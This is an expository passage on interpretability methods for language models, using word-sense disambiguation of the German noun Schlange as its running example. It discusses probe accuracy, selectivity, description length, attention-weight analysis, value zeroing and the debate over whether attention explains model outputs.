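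They had therefore written 74 harder pairs in which the two verbs are adjacent in both sentences and only the wider context helps. On these, the probes trained on ordinary pairs dropped to 54% to 64%, no better than probes of encoders with random weights. New probes, trained and tested only on the hard pairs, reached 80% to 93%, while those for random encoders stayed between 49% and 60%. The hidden states did contain the information, but the first probes had learned to rely on the easy clue.

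When Shuvo and colleagues tested the original probes from every layer on the hard pairs, the probes did best in the middle or upper layers for three of the five encoders. For the other two, one peaked at the first layer, and one did equally well there and near the top. So in most of these encoders, the early layers had captured the neighbouring word, and the probes could use context from the rest of the sentence more easily in higher layers. Tang and colleagues had no random encoder and no separate set of hard sentences, so we can't tell how much of their jump at the first layer came from easy neighbours such as *giftige* and how much from more distant cues such as *Kasse*.

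## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

When a probe picks the right sense of *Schlange* from the word's hidden state, people may take its score as support for any of three claims. The weakest is that some procedure could recover the sense from the hidden state. A stronger claim is that a simple classifier can learn to do so from few examples. The strongest is that the translation model uses this information to choose between "queue" and "snake". In the Bangla study, probes did much better than guessing even on encoders with random weights, so a good score does not show that training put the information there or made it easy to recover.

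### Why depth cannot add information

Information theory gives presence an exact meaning. Let *T* be the intended sense and *R* a hidden state. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*, in bits:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

If the two senses of *Schlange* are equally common, *H(T)* is 1 bit. A hidden state that fully determines the sense therefore contains 1 bit of information about it, while the embedding of *Schlange* contains none.

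A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no computation on *R* can increase its information about *T*. A Transformer encoder layer computes its output from the hidden states of the layer below and nothing else (its trained weights are part of the computation). If *H<sub>ℓ</sub>* stands for the hidden states at all positions after layer *ℓ*, then

$$I(T;H_0) \ge I(T;H_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;H_6)$$

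where *H*<sub>0</sub> is the list of embeddings with their positions. That list already determines the sentence, so the upper layers can't hold more about the sense than the embeddings do together. A probe on the noun alone can still improve with depth, for two reasons. Information may have moved from *Kasse* to *Schlange*, or information already at *Schlange* may have become easier to extract.

A probe's accuracy can depend on whether it reads one token position or all of them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether a short text expresses ambition. GPT-4o wrote the texts in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with ambition and one without. A probe on the last token's embedding from Llama-3-8B, a decoder-only model, scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A probe on the average of all the tokens' embeddings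 scored 87%, before any layer had mixed in context. By layer 15, a probe on the last token's hidden state alone scored 91%. Most of the information the probe needed was already in the embeddings, and the layers brought it to the last position.

Averaging hidden states works only for short texts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed ambition, the newest token's hidden state showed where those sentences were, but a running average no longer did because it had diluted the signal.

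In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extend this argument by assuming that no two sentences give a word exactly the same hidden state. A single state then identifies the whole sentence, so it holds as much information about the word's sense as the sentence does. A state of 512 32-bit numbers has 16,384 bits, more than enough to encode twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which takes about 300 bits. On this view, the hidden state at *Schlange* contains all the information in the sentence after one layer of self-attention, and any later rise in probe accuracy comes from that information becoming easier to extract.

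The assumption fails for a recurrent layer that reads only forwards, since its state at *Schlange* doesn't depend on the words that follow. In a Transformer encoder, though, the information is almost certainly present, and layer-by-layer accuracy curves mostly measure how easily a particular probe can extract it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself, using the hidden state only to tell which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Subtracting its accuracy on this control task gives the probe's selectivity:

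$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

They tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using hidden states from ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its context-free word vectors. A linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but had much more capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't consistently raise selectivity.

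*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reasons for caution. One probing method in that paper appeared to be the least selective of those compared, scoring 74.5% on the control task, but another test suggested the opposite. The paper also questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain random labels. A label that depends only on the word is in effect already there, because the hidden state usually reveals the word.

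The original control doesn't work well for word sense. If *Schlange* had one random label in all sentences, a probe could learn it from the embedding, and we would learn nothing about context from the result. A useful control has to target the shortcut that the experimenter is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched, and early positions succeed more often than late ones. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so the real probe can't beat the control by using position alone. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat it. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

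### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice knows the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels and blocks ending at *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *t<sub>S</sub>*, the total is

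$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *x* are the hidden states, *y* the labels, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* the probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* examples. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that it predicts with probability 0.95 costs 0.07 bits.

Suppose 16 sentences containing *Schlange* are sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8, and probes on two encoder layers become equally accurate after training on all 16.

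| Block | Upper layer: probability of the right sense | Bits | Lower layer: probability of the right sense | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 4 | no probe yet | 4.0 | no probe yet | 4.0 |
| Next 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Last 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 5.2 | | 12.1 |

Final accuracy is the same, but the upper layer needs less than half as many bits because its probe learns the distinction from four examples.

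On real data, description length distinguishes cases that accuracy does not. A probe on ELMo's context-free vectors got 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, which taken literally would mean that the vectors encode the random labels better. The description length, however, was 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for random labels. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the probe's random seed, while their description lengths stayed well apart.

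Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The two codes mostly agree, but they differ on two of the seven tasks in the paper's second experiment. ELMo's first layer does better on all seven under the code that includes the weights. Under the block-by-block code, the other layer does slightly better at recognising names and classifying relations between words.

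### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues object to restraining probes at all. A probe assigns a probability to each sense, and its average cost in bits, *H<sub>q</sub>*, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. So every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

Suppose again that *Schlange* has two equally common senses. If a linear probe always gives the right sense a probability of 0.8, its cross-entropy is 0.32 bits per sentence, so the hidden state holds at least 0.68 bits about the sense. If a larger probe reaches 0.95, the state holds at least 0.93 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is more informative, so there is no reason to prefer the less accurate probe. Choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is a normal part of knowing a language.

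This is hard to fault as a measure of whether information is present, but the same paper shows that estimates of it still depend on how easily a probe can extract the information. The paper measures what context contributes by taking the loss of a probe on context-free vectors and subtracting the loss of a probe on the hidden states of multilingual BERT, Google's Transformer text encoder. In theory this difference can't be negative. For parts of speech, however, it was positive in only five of eleven languages, and for Turkish it was −0.13 bits, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They explain that a probe can't learn to find everything from a finite training set. They end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, and they cite description length as one way to think about it.

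The measures can disagree about the same hidden states. For parts of speech in ELMo:

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Description length, larger probe (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | First |

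Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer do better on both the real and the random task because word identity is easier to read there. Description length treats this benefit as a real advantage, while selectivity subtracts it.

Linear probes have some particular relevance to translation models. The decoder computes its keys and values from the encoder's top layer by matrix multiplication, so what a linear probe can extract from that layer is roughly what cross-attention can pass on in one step. This argument applies only to the top layer, and the decoder also has nonlinear layers to process what it receives.

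### Probes that read the neighbouring words

A probe might also do well because the hidden state contains a rough copy of the words nearby. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small probes to identify a word's neighbours from its hidden state in BERT, choosing from 8,282 words. The probes identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. The best accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three positions away. Probes using the embeddings instead had accuracies between about 6% and 12% for all these positions.

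Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that a probe for grammar may be working out the grammar for itself from neighbouring words copied into the hidden state. They call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Random labels test whether the probe memorises, and word embeddings contain no information about neighbours. A trained encoder may outperform one with random weights only because it copies neighbours better.

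This objection applies to the claim that the encoder has determined the noun's sense, but hardly to the claim that context reaches the noun. If the state at *Schlange* contains a copy of *Kasse*, the cue has arrived, and the decoder can get it from the noun's position. But if the state holds only "*Schlange*, with *Kasse* nearby", whatever reads it must still infer the sense, and the probe may have learned to do this from its training labels.

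Testing the probe on cues it never saw in training would help to show whether the encoder represents the context or the probe has only learned to associate particular cue words with each meaning. A probe that has learned to associate *Kasse* with "queue" has not learned the same association for *Schalter* ("counter"). If it still predicts "queue" when the cue is *Schalter*, the encoder probably represents the two contexts similarly, although some of the similarity could come from the cues' own embeddings.

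A baseline that doesn't use the encoder is also useful. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) included one when probing Llama-3.1-8B for the length of the answer it was about to write. Guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, with no access to the model's internals, achieved half of that improvement, with an error of 50.5. The equivalent for ContraWSD would be a classifier that gets the noun and an average of the other words' embeddings. Tang and colleagues' embedding baseline uses only the noun, so it can't show how much of the sense can be predicted from the surrounding words without their order.

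Such shortcuts may also explain why probes on random encoders score so well. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) found that probes relied heavily on simple regularities in the test data when the encoder was random, and less when it was trained. Two probes with similar scores may therefore be using different information.

### Did the 2019 probe see its test sentences in training?

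Tang and colleagues split their data by instance, so the same sentence could appear in both the training and test sets. The paper and its appendix mention no step to prevent this, and neither links to the classifier's code, so the overlap is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Each test instance has about six others from its sentence, each with an 80% chance of landing in the training set. On those figures, only about 6 test instances in 100,000 would come from a sentence absent from the training set, so the 5,000 in the test set probably include none or almost none.

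This matters because all instances from one sentence share the same hidden state for the noun. Suppose that training pairs the state from *die Schlange an der Kasse* with "snake" and marks it incorrect, and that the test pairs the same state with "serpent". The classifier could answer by recognising the vector, without having learned to tell from context that *Schlange* means a queue here. With over half a million weights and about 40,800 training instances, it has the capacity to do this. Tang and colleagues trained for 80 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the development set. But they drew that set in the same way, so a classifier that recognised vectors would have done well on it too.

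A probe can't identify a sentence from a noun's embedding, which is the same in every sentence. If it can do so from the hidden states, any accuracy gained that way would widen the gap in accuracy between embeddings and hidden states, which is the main evidence that encoders disambiguate. It could even produce the jump at the first layer without any disambiguation, since that is where the noun's vector first differs between sentences.

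We don't know how much of the 34-point gap this explains. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the Bangla probes on trained encoders clearly beat those on random ones even in the hard sentences. The differences of a few points between layers, or between the Transformer and the recurrent model, are much less reliable. An easy way to measure the effect would be to assign each sentence a random sense, use it as the label for all instances from that sentence, and retrain the probe on the same split. A probe can beat guessing on these labels only by recognising sentences.

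Other ways of dividing the data would answer different questions.

| What training and testing keep apart | What a high test score would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Instances only | The probe may be recognising sentences |
| Sentences | It extracts the sense of familiar nouns in new sentences |
| Cue words | It doesn't depend on having learned particular cues |
| Nouns | Different nouns encode their senses in a common form that matches the translations |

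Splitting the data by sentence is the minimum. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent when probing models that answer questions about images. They kept all questions about an image, including those about its blurred and noisy copies, on the same side of the split.

Splitting by noun is much stricter. The German-English data has 84 senses at 2.4 per noun, which makes about 35 nouns, so a test set of one tenth would contain only three or four. A researcher would have to rotate the test set through all the nouns to get a stable result. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because the hidden states might encode each noun's senses clearly but in a different way for each noun. A probe trained on 31 other nouns could not learn the encoding for a new one, though a decoder trained on millions of sentences could.

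### Reading a location from the best layer

Many probing papers also name the layer where a property is located. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT handles parts of speech first, then grammar, then meaning, in regions that a probe can locate.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed this result and a similar one by other researchers. In the other study, the best layer for each task had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the expected order, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the two simplest tasks, which concern sentence length and which words occur, the correlation fell to 0.27. The differences in accuracy between layers were often tiny. For the tense of a sentence's main verb, layers 6 and 11 of BERT's 12 differed by 0.3 percentage points. In Tenney and colleagues' data, adding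 one more layer improved results most within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six of them. The word-sense curves have the same early jump, which leaves little to distinguish the higher layers.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns, for each sentence, how much weight to give each layer and token position. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences, and changing the random seed could change the pattern. On a task about swapped words, one run often gave the top layer the most weight and another did not. Averaging over sentences hides the variation between them, so the "best layer" on average may be best for few individual sentences.

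The size of the probe can change the answer too. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the hidden states to a few numbers, keeping the directions in which they varied most, and trained their ambition probe on those. In Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, the better of the two upper layers they compared changed twice:

| Numbers given to the probe | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 77% | 74% |
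| 40 | 80% | 82% |
| 80 | 83% | 86% |
| all 2,304 | 91% | 90% |

The one-point gap in the last row is too small to rely on, but the other gaps are larger than the variation between runs. The middle layer scores best with 20 numbers, and the last layer scores best with 80. Both results are valid because they measure extraction under different restrictions.

Probing results also depend on the task. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 models on two kinds of parallel between texts. For stories with the same underlying plot, every layer did poorly, with ranking scores of 0.33 to 0.35 out of 1. For parallel phrases in Latin sermons, the score rose from about 0.73 in the first layers to 0.93 or 0.94 around layers 8 and 9. But parallel phrases tend to stand close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between them scored 0.98.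 The rise may therefore largely show where distance becomes easy to extract, rather than where rhetorical structure is located.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A model can carry information that has no bearing on its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the colours, sizes and materials of other objects in the scene almost perfectly, although the answer was only "yes" or "no". An encoder could likewise store the sense of *Schlange* in a form that the decoder does not use. To test whether the decoder uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the translation changes.

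Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates the same two sources of error mathematically. A model may predict badly because its representation has lost information, or because the part that turns the representation into a prediction uses it badly. A probe replaces that part with a newly trained one, so the probe's accuracy reveals little about how well the original part works.

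McGovern and colleagues compared probing with prompting. Probes on the Llama models found the parallel phrases with a score of 0.93, but models from the same family scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted to rank the phrases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the prompted task, so the instructions were workable. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, and the hidden states they read could reveal how far apart the phrases were. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue, which may explain part of the gap. The scores alone therefore don't show that the Llama models hold information about rhetoric and fail to use it.

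## How self-attention brings context into a word's hidden state

Probes can usually recover the sense of *Schlange* from the noun's hidden state after one encoder layer, but they don't show how the cue got there. In a Transformer encoder, only self-attention moves information between positions, so we can trace the cue by working through one layer.

### One layer, step by step

Each head in the original Transformer scores every position by the dot product of that position's key with the noun's query. Suppose in one head of the first layer, the noun's own score is 11.1 higher than the score of *Kasse*. Each key has 64 numbers, so the head divides both scores by √64, or 8, which reduces the gap to 1.39. The softmax then exponentiates the scaled scores, and since *e*<sup>1.39</sup> is about 4, the noun gets about four times as much weight as *Kasse*. If we ignore the other words, the weights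 are about 0.8 for the noun and 0.2 for *Kasse*.

The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, and an output matrix turns the sum back into 512 numbers. Leaving out constant terms, adding the results of all eight heads to the noun's existing vector gives

$$h'_i = h_i + \sum_{m=1}^{8}\sum_j a^{(m)}_{ij}\, f_m(h_j), \qquad f_m(h_j) = h_j\, W_V^{(m)}\, W_O^{(m)}$$

Here *a<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>(*m*)</sup> is the weight that head *m* gives to position *j* when it updates position *i*, and *f<sub>m</sub>*(*h<sub>j</sub>*) is the value vector of position *j* multiplied by the output matrix. The layer rescales the sum to a standard spread (layer normalisation), passes the result through the feed-forward network, and normalises again.

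The term *h<sub>i</sub>* comes from the residual connection, which adds the noun's existing vector to the output of the attention heads. A head could therefore give all its weight to *Kasse* without removing the vector for *Schlange* from the sum.

With the same two-number vectors as before, (1, 1) for *Schlange* and (0, 2) for *Kasse*, a single head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives

(1, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (1.8, 2.2)

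which leans towards "queue". If the cue is *giftig*, at (2, 0), the result is (2.2, 1.8), which leans towards "snake".

"The encoder stores the context" and "attention carries the context" can therefore both be true of the same layer. Attention brought the extra 0.4 from *Kasse* into the noun's hidden state, where it remains after the attention weights are no longer used. The next layer takes (1.8, 2.2) as input, or the decoder does if this is the last encoder layer.

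In later layers, *Schlange* can also get the cue from *Kasse* indirectly. After the first layer, the state at *der* or *an* may contain information from *Kasse*, and *Schlange* can attend to that position even though the word there has nothing to do with queues. From the second layer on, an attention weight therefore shows which position the head read from, but not which word the information originally came from.

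### What ambiguous nouns attend to

Tang and colleagues examined these weights in the Transformers they had probed, averaging them over all the heads in each layer. In the first layer, the highest weight was on the noun's own position for 87% of the ambiguous nouns in the German-English model and 90% in the German-French model. The average weight on the noun itself dropped sharply in the second layer.

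They compared the ambiguous nouns with nouns in general, which they found with an automatic tagger. The ambiguous nouns gave less weight to themselves and more to the context. To see whether that weight went to a few words or to the whole sentence, they calculated the entropy of the weights:

$$E_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ti}\,\log a_{ti}$$

where *a<sub>ti</sub>* is the weight that word *t* gives to word *i* in a sentence of *n* words. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one word gets everything. With four words and logarithms to base 2, equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 2 bits, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits.

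From the second layer on, attention from ambiguous nouns had lower entropy than attention from nouns in general. More of it went to other words, but it was concentrated on fewer of them, as we would expect if the heads were finding cues. Entropy roughly rose and then fell with depth. Tang and colleagues suggest that the encoder first draws on the whole sentence and later concentrates on the most relevant words.

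They conclude that self-attention can recognise ambiguous nouns. This is possible even in the first layer, where the query depends only on the noun's embedding and position, because training can give *Schlange* a query that favours other words. But the test set has only about 35 German nouns, and they may differ from other nouns in more than ambiguity. For example, frequent nouns may attend differently from rare ones, and the paper describes no matching by frequency. A comparison with unambiguous nouns of similar frequency and position would be more convincing.

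The paper also describes a slightly odd way of merging the weights of words split into several tokens. It describes adding the weights when the split word is attending and averaging them when it is receiving attention, but the reverse would keep each word's weights adding up to 1. If this description is accurate, the self-weight results are safer than the entropy results, because a noun's weight on itself is the same under both methods and the entropy is not.

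### How the first layer can do so much

Probe accuracy rises most at the first layer, even though most nouns there give their highest attention weight to themselves. If attention is mostly on *Schlange*, these results don't explain where the information about the queue comes from.

Part of the answer is that the noun's own contribution hardly affects the probe's result. In the first layer, the embedding of *Schlange* and its value vector are the same in every sentence, apart from the position signal. In the example above, the self-weight of 0.8 adds (0.8, 0.8) whether the cue is *Kasse* or *giftig*. The remaining 0.2 of the weight produces the entire difference between (1.8, 2.2) and (2.2, 1.8), which is enough for a linear probe to tell them apart.

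The highest attention weight can still be small. In a 20-word sentence, a noun's weight on itself could be 0.15 and still be higher than its weight on any other word, while the other 19 words together receive 0.85.

Averaging over heads can hide even more. If seven heads give all their weight to *Schlange* and the eighth gives all of its weight to *Kasse*, the average self-weight is 0.875, even though one head attends only to the cue word. The weights for each head would show whether this happens, but Tang and colleagues report only the averages.

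The likely overlap between the probe's training and test sentences may explain some of the jump as well.

### From weights to contributions

A weight only says how much of a vector a head takes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that actually enters the sum:

$$\left\lVert a_{ij}\, f(h_j) \right\rVert$$

If *f*(*h<sub>j</sub>*) is close to zero, position *j* adds almost nothing, however large its weight. They tested this on BERT using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very high weights on the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. The separator's transformed vectors were short, and they tended to be shorter where the weights were higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06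 for ordinary words.

In BERT, common words also had less influence because their transformed vectors tended to be shorter. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). If a translation encoder behaves the same way, *der* contributes less to *Schlange* than *Kasse* does at the same weight.

This also happens in newer models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied five language models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*. Such models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, but that token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head.

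Direction matters as well as length, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points the same way as the total output *o<sub>i</sub>*:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} f(h_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert f(h_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos\left(o_i, f(h_j)\right)$$

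These contributions add up to 1, and a position that works against the total has a negative contribution. To test the measure, the researchers ranked tokens by importance in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights did the most damage at every removal rate, and raw attention was the least effective ranking. The main comparison excluded first tokens and others like them. Including them would have made the attention-based rankings perform even worse.

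In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions for tokens after the first, and the weight multiplied by the alignment explained 83%. For the first token, the weight explained just 8%. These percentages depend on how a contribution is defined, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the definition is useful.

None of these measures includes the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added it. They split the output of the attention step into a part from other positions and a part from the word itself, and compared the lengths:

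$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde h_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert + \lVert \tilde h_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The estimated share of context in BERT's base version fell with each component they included.

| What the estimate includes | Average share from other positions |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
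| The same, plus the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% |

In the *Schlange* example, the context part is (0, 0.4) and the noun's own part is (1.8, 1.8), which gives a ratio of 14%. So a layer can settle the word's sense while mixing in only a little context. Models with fewer layers mix in more context per layer, with a ratio of 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

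*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that this ratio understates the role of context, because the vector carried by the residual connection already contains context from the layers below. The objection is fair for upper layers, but it doesn't apply to the first, where that vector contains only the word's embedding and position.

The same paper proposes value zeroing. To measure how much *Schlange* depends on *Kasse* in a given layer, we set the value vector of *Kasse* to zero in every head, leave all the attention weights as they were, and compute the layer's output again. The score is the cosine distance between the noun's two output states:

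$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde h_i,\; \tilde h_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

where the second state is the one computed without the value vector of position *j*. Deleting *Kasse* from the input would be cruder, because the weights on all the other words would change too. Value zeroing also takes in the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network, since it compares the outputs of the complete layer.

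The four measures split credit for the state (1.8, 2.2) between the two words as follows, with lengths and distances converted to shares. The calculation omits the feed-forward network and normalisation.

| Measure | *Schlange* | *Kasse* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Length of the weighted vector | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Contribution weight | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Value zeroing | 0.30 | 0.70 |

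Value zeroing assigns most of the influence to *Kasse* because the noun's own value vector mainly repeats what the residual connection already supplies. But both distances are tiny (0.005 and 0.002), and converting them to shares hides how little the hidden state changed.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". The paper hid the verb from BERT and compared how well each measure identified "pictures" as the source of the hidden verb's state. Value zeroing attributed more to the cue than the other measures of context mixing did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

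Across BERT's layers, the cue's value zeroing score had a correlation of 0.65 with how easily a probe could tell singular from plural, compared with 0.52 for vector length and 0.10 for raw attention weights. However, BERT has only 12 layers, and probe performance rose steadily through them, so any measure that tends to grow with depth would correlate well with it. Another test compared the scores with the drop in the model's confidence when a word was blanked out. Value zeroing again had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.26.

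It also measures any change in the hidden state, including those unrelated to word sense. To solve the first-layer puzzle, a researcher could zero the value vector of *Kasse* in one head at a time and check whether a sense probe still predicts "queue". That would identify the heads that transmit the cue, which none of the four measures can do alone.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

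Many papers in the 2010s presented attention maps as explanations of a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the most attention were responsible for the output. Their main models, which classified texts or answered questions about them, had a recurrent encoder with one attention layer on top.

The first test compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Kendall's τ is 1 if both rank the words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Its averages for the recurrent models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

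Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models. One model had classified a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by just 0.006.

The comparison model had no recurrent encoder, so each hidden state contained information about only one word, and τ was between 0.48 and 0.84. This is likely because attention to a state means attention to a word only if the encoder hasn't mixed information from different words. In the recurrent model, the state at "was" may already contain much of the review, including "waste", so moving the attention there loses little information. If so, the better an encoder distributes context, the less one can learn about individual words from its attention map.

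Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but not their argument from changed weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Finding a second set of weights also doesn't make the first set a wrong account of what the model did, since attention may offer one explanation among several.

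Some of the tasks didn't need attention, so we can't draw conclusions about attention from them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a model to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

They also trained complete models to match the original models' predictions with attention weights as different as possible. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each to guide a simple classifier that processes every word in isolation. This classifier scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights also scored clearly higher than the alternatives on two other datasets, while the two sets scored the same on a fourth, about types of anaemia. So the learned weights usually contain information about which words matter, even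 if a model can make the same predictions without them.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to measure the importance of input words and recommends input saliency methods, such as those based on gradients, instead. These methods help show which word mattered to the output, but they are less helpful for finding where in the network that word was mixed in. In the value-zeroing experiments, gradient-based scores for the cue were high mainly in BERT's early layers and fell as probe performance rose, with correlations of −0.86 to −0.97.

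In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation matches what people expect, and a faithful one correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. The attention patterns of German nouns are plausible, since a reader would also look for context around an ambiguous word. Testing whether they are faithful requires disabling the attention heads.

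### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for word sense in Pythia, a family of decoder-only English language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Rivière and Trott could also see when the relevant heads developed.

Rivière and Trott took their sentences from *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), a dataset of 112 ambiguous words. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each sense, which makes six pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one cue, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People rated how related the two uses of the word were, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same sense). Rivière and Trott used only the 504 pairs with ambiguous nouns, because the cue for a verb comes after it, too late for a decoder-only model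 to use when it processes the verb.

For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the two hidden states of the noun. They then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings this distance explained (*R*²). At the best layer, *R*² was 0.15 for the 14M model, 0.524 for the 410M model and 0.598 for the 6.9B model, compared with 0.64 for human raters. The 14M model is therefore weak at disambiguation, although its small size makes its internals easier to study.

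*R*² rose sharply around training steps 1,000 and 2,000, out of 143,000, and was close to its final value by step 2,000. At about the same time, attention from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly" increased in two of the four heads in layer 3. By the end of training, head 2 gave the cue an average weight of 0.76. The 410M model had many such heads, most of them in layers 1 to 4 and some in the last three layers.

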